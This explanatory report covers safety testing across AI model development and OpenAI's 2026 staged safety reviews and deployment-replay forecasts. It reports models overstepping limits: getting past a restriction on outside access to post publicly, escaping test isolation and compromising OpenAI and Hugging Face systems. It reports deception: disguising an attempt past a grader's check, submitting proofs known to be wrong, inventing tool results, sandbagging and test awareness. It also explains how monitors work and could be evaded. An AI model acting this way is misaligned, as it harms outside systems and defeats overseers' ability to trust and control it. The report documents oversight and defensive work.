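# How safety testing fits into the development of generative AI models

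## The stages of building a model and the kinds of safety test

A generative AI model is a computer program that learns to produce text, images, video or code from a very large number of examples rather than from hand-written rules. Safety testing means looking for harm the model could do or help with, and for gaps in the protections around it. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each model many times: during training, before their own staff use it, and before the public does.

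The timing of a safety test matters because developers have fewer ways to fix a problem as the work goes on. If they find it while choosing the training data, they can change the data, but in the week of release they can do little more than adjust a filter or postpone the date. Starting again is rarely realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

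### What a test can still change at each stage

Developers start by collecting training data from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out some of what they do not want the model to learn. The full model does not exist yet, so they can test only the filter and small trial models. Most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). There is decent evidence that keeping knowledge out works better than removing it later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The suppression held up well against up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) meant to restore the missing knowledge. *Pristine Models* (2026) found that in image generators, the more strongly a method removed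 unwanted concepts after training, the more useful knowledge it damaged.

However, filtering can remove harmless material too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the harmful material but removed over 8% of the training data, and only 44% of what it removed was harmful. Filtering also cannot deal with restrictions that nobody thought of until after training.

Developers can do a lot of other preparation at this point. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should do most risk management before the main training run, because strong security takes a long time to build and there is not yet pressure to release the model. They also recommend using the known relation between computing power and performance to forecast which dangerous abilities the model will probably develop.

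Pre-training comes next. This is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns from the whole mass of data, and it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Along the way developers save checkpoints, copies of the model at one point in its training, and they can test a checkpoint while the training goes on. Such tests mostly track whether the model is becoming good at something dangerous sooner than expected. A worrying result can lead the developer to pause the run, tighten security against theft or plan more safety work for later. Taking something out of the model is much harder. A developer who discovers at the end of pre-training that the data was wrong must either pay for the run again or work around the problem. (There may be some room for action during the run itself: *DETER* (2026) reports that suppressing a subject during pre-training,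 on top of filtering, made it substantially harder to restore by fine-tuning than filtering alone did.)

After pre-training, a model has learned a great deal but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers teach it to do so by showing it examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises those they do not. They typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. This is the natural stage for fixing bad behaviour, since another round needs far less computing power than another pre-training run. But post-training also adds abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this stage and from letting models compute for longer when in use. A test that finds no worrying capabilities at the end of pre-training is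 therefore weak evidence about the finished model.

The developer's own staff and systems then begin to use the model, often well before any release. This step is called internal deployment. For a long time, developers did little testing specifically to decide whether a model was ready for it. Anthropic described a change in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. (A system card is a report on a model's tests and their results that the developer publishes with the model.) The company had previously allowed internal use as soon as the tests run during training looked good enough, but for this model it added a 24-hour review. The review found no reason to hold the model back. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use by staff, and Anthropic then adjusted the training.

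In that episode, internal use exposed problems that the tests had missed while the company could still retrain the model, but it also meant that a model with those problems was already working inside the company's systems. After a bad result at this stage, the company can remove the model's permissions, narrow the group of users or send the model back to post-training. The main drawback is delay to the company's own work. People disagree about how carefully developers handle this step. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports the view of two research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, that laboratories have many times gone without internal safeguards. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests requiring at least 10 days of testing before any other internal use of a new checkpoint, perhaps rising to 90.

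Some developers first release a model to a few chosen customers. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview after tests showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It left the model unchanged but gave access only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work, and so gave up the sales a general release would have brought. Anthropic said its written safety policy had not required the decision.

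By the time a model is released to the public, most of the changes a developer can still make are outside the model itself. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that tests before the June release found the model responded worse than its predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that its chat product gives the model before each conversation, and left fixing the problem in training to future releases. Changing the system prompt is quick and cheap, but it works only where the developer controls the instructions.

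Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. Once it is released, nobody can recall it, and users can remove safeguards from it more easily than from a closed model. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) strongly emphasizes analysis before development starts, when developers can still change their plans for data and training.

A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can keep changing its safeguards after launch. Anthropic revised one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of publishing the system card. But updates can make earlier test results outdated, because new tools or a longer memory can make a model more capable even if its parameters stay the same. Several companies therefore promise to test again before major updates or at fixed intervals.

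### Four kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. For example, a tester might give an AI agent real software and count how many of the security flaws it finds. In one competition described in the *International AI Safety Report*, an agent found 77% of the flaws.

An alignment evaluation measures what a model tends to do, including when nobody has asked for anything harmful. For example, a tester might give the model a mathematical problem that is too hard for it and check whether it admits that it failed. An early version of Mythos Preview sometimes submitted proofs that, as far as Anthropic could tell, it knew to be wrong.

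Red-teaming is a search, by people or programs, for inputs and situations that make a model fail. It differs from the other kinds of safety test mainly in having no fixed list of questions. For instance, Anthropic's security specialists tried to get that same early version to steal its own parameters, and it refused even under pressure. A red team can also discover that the standard tests are measuring the wrong thing. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. Testers had worried about dangerous knowledge from training, and now had to consider knowledge that a user supplies while using the model.

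Guardrail testing checks the protections in or around a model that block or flag harmful use, such as trained refusals or a classifier (a smaller program that sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable). The company xAI has used a simple version, in which it tests a model on a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Its own condition for release is that the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 of them. A useful test also includes harmless questions, because otherwise a guardrail that blocks everything would pass.

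These tests need different versions of the model. Developers often run capability evaluations on a helpful-only model, which has no refusal training. A model that refuses every question about hacking would score zero on a hacking test, even if someone who stole it or got past its refusals could use it to hack. Guardrail tests need the finished product, because they test its classifiers and system prompt.

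Anthropic's June 2026 release shows how much safeguards can change test results. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameters. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Mythos 5, without those classifiers, was more capable at hacking than any other model Anthropic had evaluated. Someone who tested only the public product would have underestimated the model's hacking ability by about one generation.

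### Why a score can mislead

Even with the right version of the model, a score depends on the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control program through which a model carries out a test task (many sources say "scaffolding"). A model that can run its own code and correct its mistakes will usually do better than the same model answering in one attempt. Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's strongest performance, whether by improving the harness, allowing more computing time or fine-tuning the model for the task. If testers put in less effort than a determined criminal would, the score will understate what the criminal could get the model to do. OpenAI's policy therefore treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

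Tests can also overstate what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap" in which models often do better on tests than in real work, partly because the test questions have leaked into the training data and partly because real tasks are messier. A high score is therefore some reason for concern, but it does not show that the model could complete a harmful project in practice.

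Testing is also harder when models recognise, or appear to recognise, that they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test gives little evidence of how it behaves when it does not recognise one. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behaviour tests, though the model did not necessarily write this down. OpenAI reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

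For capability evaluations, the corresponding worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A model that hid its skill at a dangerous task would look safer than it is. Developers can partly address both problems. In the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for sandbagging on the dangerous-capability tests and ran some behaviour tests on a variant in which it had suppressed the internal signals of test awareness.

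### From results to decisions

Companies use test results to make decisions mainly through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises stronger protections. A typical threshold is the point where a model could significantly help a person with only basic technical training to make a biological weapon. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. When a model crosses a threshold, the company usually has to secure it better against theft and add guardrails before release. Some policies also set a higher threshold that requires protections during development.

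Campos and colleagues call this "if-then" logic and illustrate it with an invented case. If a model solves 60% of a certain set of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of a defined amount of economic damage below 1%. They concede that such numerical links are currently hard to establish. Most companies state their thresholds in words, which leaves considerable room for judgement about whether a model has crossed one.

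Safety testing seems to rely increasingly on judgement. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests that they were no longer very informative, and the company had to rely on trends and its staff's impressions. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, raises a related problem: the main companies tie their decisions on release, safeguards and monitoring to thresholds that depend on test results, so models that can recognise a test cast doubt on those decisions as well as on the results.

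A safety case is a more demanding way to justify a decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of a given activity are adequately managed. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), from Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour, outlines what a safety case would need to contain for the risk that a model works against its developer. The developer would have to show that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that people would notice if the model reasoned about it. Tests on a finished model mainly provide evidence for the second claim. Evidence for the others has to come from the training process, records of internal use and study of the model's reasoning.

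Partly for this reason, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases that a developer writes only after development, to justify a release. It draws a comparison with aircraft engines. Engine makers test what happens when a bird hits the blades, but that test is one step in a safety argument that runs through the engine's whole life.

Readers can compare developers' safety testing by asking when the tests run, who runs them, and what a bad result can stop. The timing determines which of the remedies described above are still available. A company's own staff can test every checkpoint, but they are less independent than outside testers because they work for the company that wants to release the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint,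 shortly before the public release, when any harm from training or internal use might already have happened.

The companies' policies use similar vocabulary but differ in what a bad result can stop. In METR's comparison of twelve policies as they stood in December 2025, nine set conditions for holding back a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions only for holding back a release, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, set neither kind.

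## OpenAI: tests during training, before internal use and before release

OpenAI's older safety rules mostly concern whether to release a model. In 2026 the company also began stopping work much earlier in development. It took a model away from its own staff, paused part of its training for two weeks, and proposed that no large training run should continue without written evidence about its safety. OpenAI made most of these changes while developing Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, after other models had caused trouble during internal use and testing.

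### Who tests, who advises and who decides

OpenAI sets out its rules on dangerous abilities in its Preparedness Framework. With the first version, a beta from December 2023, OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group, made up of experts from across the company who help its leaders and board with safety decisions. It also aimed to repeat its safety tests whenever the effective computing power behind its models doubled. SaferAI, in *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, called this a substantial improvement on Anthropic's policy at the time, which was to test at every fourfold increase. Researchers had already seen a new ability emerge fully within a fivefold increase, so a dangerous one might appear between widely spaced tests.

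The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must do this during development, even if it never plans to release the model, so the finding also restricts training and testing.

The head of preparedness works in the Safety Systems department. According to a job listing that SiliconANGLE (2025) described, this person develops threat models (accounts of how someone could do harm with a model), runs the capability evaluations, sets thresholds and determines when a model needs more safeguards. Staff summarise the test results in one report and the safeguards in another, and both go to the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what safeguards to require. The group cannot block a release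 by itself, because OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of its older Preparedness Framework to legal duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation and says it includes practices beyond what the law requires. The newer document covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which includes a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user". It is less definite about when tests happen, stating that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle.

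In August OpenAI said that it would revise the Preparedness Framework too, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that another version was in preparation. In the meantime, the company announced its stricter practices in separate posts and guidelines.

### Failures in internal use that the tests had missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reported that the company had paused internal use of an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. While a limited group of staff was using the model under monitoring, it behaved in ways that the existing tests had not captured.

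Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, which the company uses for internal messaging, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restriction on outside access, then published its entry. OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it to set a series of new records.

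In another case, the model noticed that other systems had successful but private solutions to its problem, and tried to get them from the system that graded the task. When an automatic check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and tried again, telling the user that it was doing this to get around the check.

OpenAI draws two lessons about testing from these cases. A test should last about as long as the real work, because a model that works for days has many more chances to go wrong than one that works for minutes. Testers also need to look at the whole sequence of actions, because each step can seem acceptable even when nobody would have approved the result.

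The company then turned the failures it had seen into new adversarial tests, which it calls incident-derived evaluations, and used them to improve the model and the protections around it. For example, it found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training the model to remember them helped it stay within its limits for longer. It also built a monitor that reads a whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it.

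Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff judged all the missed cases to be of low severity. One was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out. OpenAI then resumed limited internal use, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

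This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the new tests would catch the next kind of failure. The replayed situations came from the same period of use in which OpenAI had learned what to look for. As the company points out, a replay also cannot guarantee that the model will attempt the same thing again. OpenAI reports that better results on the incident-derived tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but it gives no figures.

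Mowshowitz makes a related objection in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. Finding problems in limited use can work if the developer uses them to identify the underlying cause, but Mowshowitz writes that a developer who only patches each new symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". The training on remembering instructions looks more like a fix to a cause, while the session monitor would be useful whatever the cause.

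### A hacking test that reached outside systems

A more serious failure happened that July while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the result in general terms. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had instructed them to target it.

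The response began as a security incident on 5 July, the day after an internal service that the models had been using became unstable and stopped. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives this chronology and reports that OpenAI investigated with the security firm CrowdStrike as an outside adviser. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own reports.

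The model mainly responsible was an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from before Astra. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model, so tests run just before a release would never have covered it. Capability evaluations also had to become safer to run, because testers want to see a model at its most capable and without refusals, which is when it is most dangerous to the systems around it.

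### Checks during training, and the case of Astra

Right after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided which types of work could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains what the company changed next.

OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on internal deployment and on reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models. It did not monitor every training run or test in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol.

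The new monitoring works in stages. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators check the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

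Astra was still in development when these rules took effect. On 7 August OpenAI determined, from preliminary evidence, that the model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. In response, it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for any work involving the model. Some of Astra's training and tests already met that standard, but much of the work had to wait until it could be moved to better-protected systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

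On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. The level requires safeguards during development, so a finding in the week of release would have come too late.

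### Written evidence before a training run continues

On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited internet access while working on a task that involved searching, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The new monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. If this alert belonged to the highest class, that was much longer than the half hour in the August rule. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and then blocked the route in two independent layers.

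During that halt, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices, and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

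OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability. It is still working on a framework to codify the practices. The more immediate change is that the company has to document its argument between stretches of training, when it can still stop the next one, and an unexplained incident is then a reason not to continue. From December, some outsiders can also check this documentation, because staff of the non-profit laboratory Transluce will have access to it under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

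### The three stages since November

On 18 November OpenAI brought these practices together in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. To move from one stage to the next, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or hold back a release. The table follows the account in 日本時事新聞.

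| Stage | Where the model works | Tests and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated systems, for training, testing and research | Attacks on the isolation by OpenAI's strongest models; monitoring of all frontier-model use; tests of how easy the model is to monitor |
| Internal deployment | In the ordinary work of staff, with access to the internet, Slack and the company's source code | Before entry, tests for evading restrictions, and replays of past coding sessions; during use, monitoring of all frontier-model use |
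| External deployment | With the public and outside organisations | Before release, more alignment and safety tests, automated attacks, outside testing of the most capable models, and a review of alerts from internal use; after release, investigation of misuse |

In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. The model may not have finished its safety training. Researchers sometimes use much larger set-ups than a customer would, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Training also involves enormous numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

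Some of the tests measure how far staff could trust the monitoring. A model that writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing this down, so OpenAI tests whether a model's reasoning reveals such intentions, both during training and before release. If a model became harder to monitor, a lack of alerts would be weaker evidence that it was behaving well.

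OpenAI now runs separate tests before it deploys a model internally. Some check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see how the new model tends to behave, which the company also calls deployment simulation. During internal use, the classifiers against hacking and biological weapons have the same configuration as in the public product, so this stage also gives some evidence about the safeguards that customers will get.

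Results from one stage also feed into the next. Before a release, staff review the alerts from internal use to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats monitoring of training and internal use as one way of measuring alignment, alongside fixed tests for known risks and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The case of the long-running model is a good reason to combine these methods, because monitoring its use revealed behaviour that the fixed tests had missed.

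The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at any stage, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Once someone decides to stop a research model, a central control system cuts off its output within 35 seconds of the instruction, even if the researchers' own programs have no way to stop. The system would have saved little time on 20 September if most of the two and a half hours was spent deciding whether to stop.

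### What the changes cost

In its August post, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though this varies substantially between kinds of training and testing. The percentage does not apply to OpenAI's total computing, which also includes updating the models' parameters and other work. But reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt tasks a huge number of times, so a fifth more computing for each monitored attempt adds up to a considerable amount.

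The delays probably hurt OpenAI more. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards. The halt in September added about eleven days. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not put a figure on the cost.

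Staff also lost a tool they liked when the company withdrew the long-running model. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought it a good sign for safety that the company had done so "at expense to internal acceleration". After access returned, the first version of the new safeguards interrupted people more than necessary, and OpenAI had to keep adjusting it. Disruptions like these give a developer a reason to keep pauses short. Because OpenAI paused anyway, the 2026 pauses are fairly good evidence that a bad result can stop work there, at least for a few weeks and when the failure is hard to dispute.

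### When models do the testing

OpenAI increasingly uses models to test other models. Its strongest models attack the isolation around its research systems, automated attackers probe a new model before release, and automated investigators examine suspicious activity. The company expects models to do most of its security work soon. Sandbagging could then be a problem in the testing model as well as in the model being tested.

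Poor effort is hard to notice in this kind of work, unlike in speeding up a program, where a bad job leaves the program slow. A model that does a bad job of looking for holes in a security system reports that it found none, which is also what an honest tester would report about a secure system. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence when nobody knows how hard the tester tried.

Developers have some partial remedies. They could plant flaws and count how many the model finds, although a model that recognises the exercise might try harder than usual. They could have people or a different model repeat a sample of the work, though an older model may miss attacks that a newer one could find. They could also describe the same task in several ways and treat a large difference in the results as a warning.

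## Replaying real conversations to predict how a new model will behave

The replays of coding sessions that OpenAI runs before internal use are one form of deployment simulation. OpenAI also uses the method to forecast how a chatbot will behave with the public. The company takes real conversations with an earlier model, has the unreleased model write the next reply in each, and counts how often the replies are bad. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents this as an addition to older tests, which the company still considers necessary for rare and severe harms.

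Many older tests cannot provide such a count because testers deliberately chose difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company built its "challenging prompts" around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, so the error rates do not represent average use. A model that fails 5% of these prompts might fail once in 10,000 ordinary replies or once in a million. A developer needs a representative sample of ordinary conversations to find out which.

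### How to run a replay

The procedure in Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
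3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any important discoveries to the list of known behaviours, fix the grading instructions for each one, and grade the replies. The share that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

For example, if the grader flags 20 of 200,000 replies for some behaviour, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.

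OpenAI tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as sexual material or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading, and for those nine it could also read the reasoning of the model being graded.

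### How close the forecasts came

The easiest thing to predict is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues focused on rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. For disallowed content, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 such cases (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, the replays were right about 84% of changes that large. The replays were less accurate when smaller changes were included. Of all 27 changes in disallowed content, they predicted 20 correctly, and the challenging prompts 16.

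Thirteen cases from three launches is a small sample, but the challenging prompts had an obvious weakness. All four models scored perfectly on the extremism prompts, so these prompts gave no sign that the real rate would rise from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The replays did indicate a rise, but underestimated its size.

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times for the predicted rates. It measures error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the true rate by the smaller. If the forecast is 10 bad replies per 100,000 and the error is 1.5 times, the true rate is either about 6.7 or 15 per 100,000. About half of the forecasts had a larger error than 1.5 times. Some of the error is chance, because a forecast of 10 per 100,000 from 200,000 replies rests on only 20 flagged replies, and another sample could easily have contained 15 or 25.

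The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
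| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was excellent, as the replays correctly predicted that the rate would roughly triple. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a web search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. The forecast implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled.

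A much simpler forecast would have been that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. The replays were closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was no better. They were also closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer most needs to get those cases right, but nobody knows before launch which ones they will be.

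The timing also makes the result a little weaker than a true prediction. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before it first looked at the real rates. The published forecasts are the April ones, which were made without knowledge of the outcome but too late to inform the launch. The March forecasts did not beat the challenging prompts by a statistically significant margin.

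The calculator hacking result is also retrospective. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release. This is encouraging because a replay can reveal a new failure even when the old model's conversations contain no example of it. But calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how well the audit would find rarer ones.

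To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one did not, and the mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they generated replies through a different software pipeline from the one used for real traffic. They have since corrected this. If they are right about the cause, later forecasts should be considerably better.

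OpenAI says it has used what it learned from replays in deployment decisions, but it does not describe a case where a forecast delayed a launch. It also acknowledges that occasional large errors make it hard to know whether a predicted jump is real. For now, a forecast of bad behavior seems more useful as a reason to investigate than as a reason to stop a release by itself.

### Whether a model can tell a replay from real use

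Replays should also reduce evaluation awareness, because almost all of the model's input comes from a real conversation. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests.

Those conventional tests were coding and mathematics benchmarks and scenarios designed to provoke cheating or deception. Many were easy to recognize as tests from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The comparison left out the challenging prompts, which also come from real traffic and might have looked more natural. When GPT-5.2 mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

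In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In an actual forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might notice that it did not write them. The forecasts for GPT-5.4, which continued GPT-5.2's conversations, offer some reassurance. In 2.7 of every 100,000 of these replies, GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 2.2 in real use. This measure would not detect a model that recognised the test but did not mention it.

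### How many conversations a rare failure needs

Suppose that a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of replies, independently each time. The chance that a single reply does not show it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n replies shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs this second number to be 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n ≈ 3/p. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 replies, p is 0.00001 and the tester needs about 300,000 samples. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) apply the same arithmetic in reverse and calculate that 100,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with a rate of about 0.003%.

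An audit may overlook a single odd reply, so Williams and colleagues assumed that theirs would reliably catch a new behaviour only if it appeared at least 10 times. With about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, they could rule out only new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000. Measuring how often a behaviour occurs takes even more data. A tester needs about 100 cases to get the typical chance error down to 10%, which means 10 million replies for a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000.

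OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million replies. But a product that wrote 100 million replies a day would produce about ten such failures daily, which may be tolerable if they are rude answers but not if they are working instructions for a weapon.

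As one remedy, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. If 1% of conversations contained nearly all the failures of some kind, a tester could sample only those and divide the measured rate by 100, which would cut the number of samples needed about a hundredfold. OpenAI has also described a method called LASER that uses simple classifiers together with reasoning models to find the most valuable data for safety tests. But testers have to know roughly where to look, so this approach helps less with failures that nobody expects.

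Pernice and Aranguri, from MIT and the AI company Goodfire, instead use a version of a model with less safety training, in which harmful behaviour is common, to estimate how often the safer version would show it. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, this took 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. If the same reduction held for a leading model, a test that needs 300,000 samples would need only 10,000.

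### Long tasks with tools

Replaying a chat is relatively safe because the output is text, but an agent can also delete files or send messages. If the unreleased model worked on live systems during a replay, it could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

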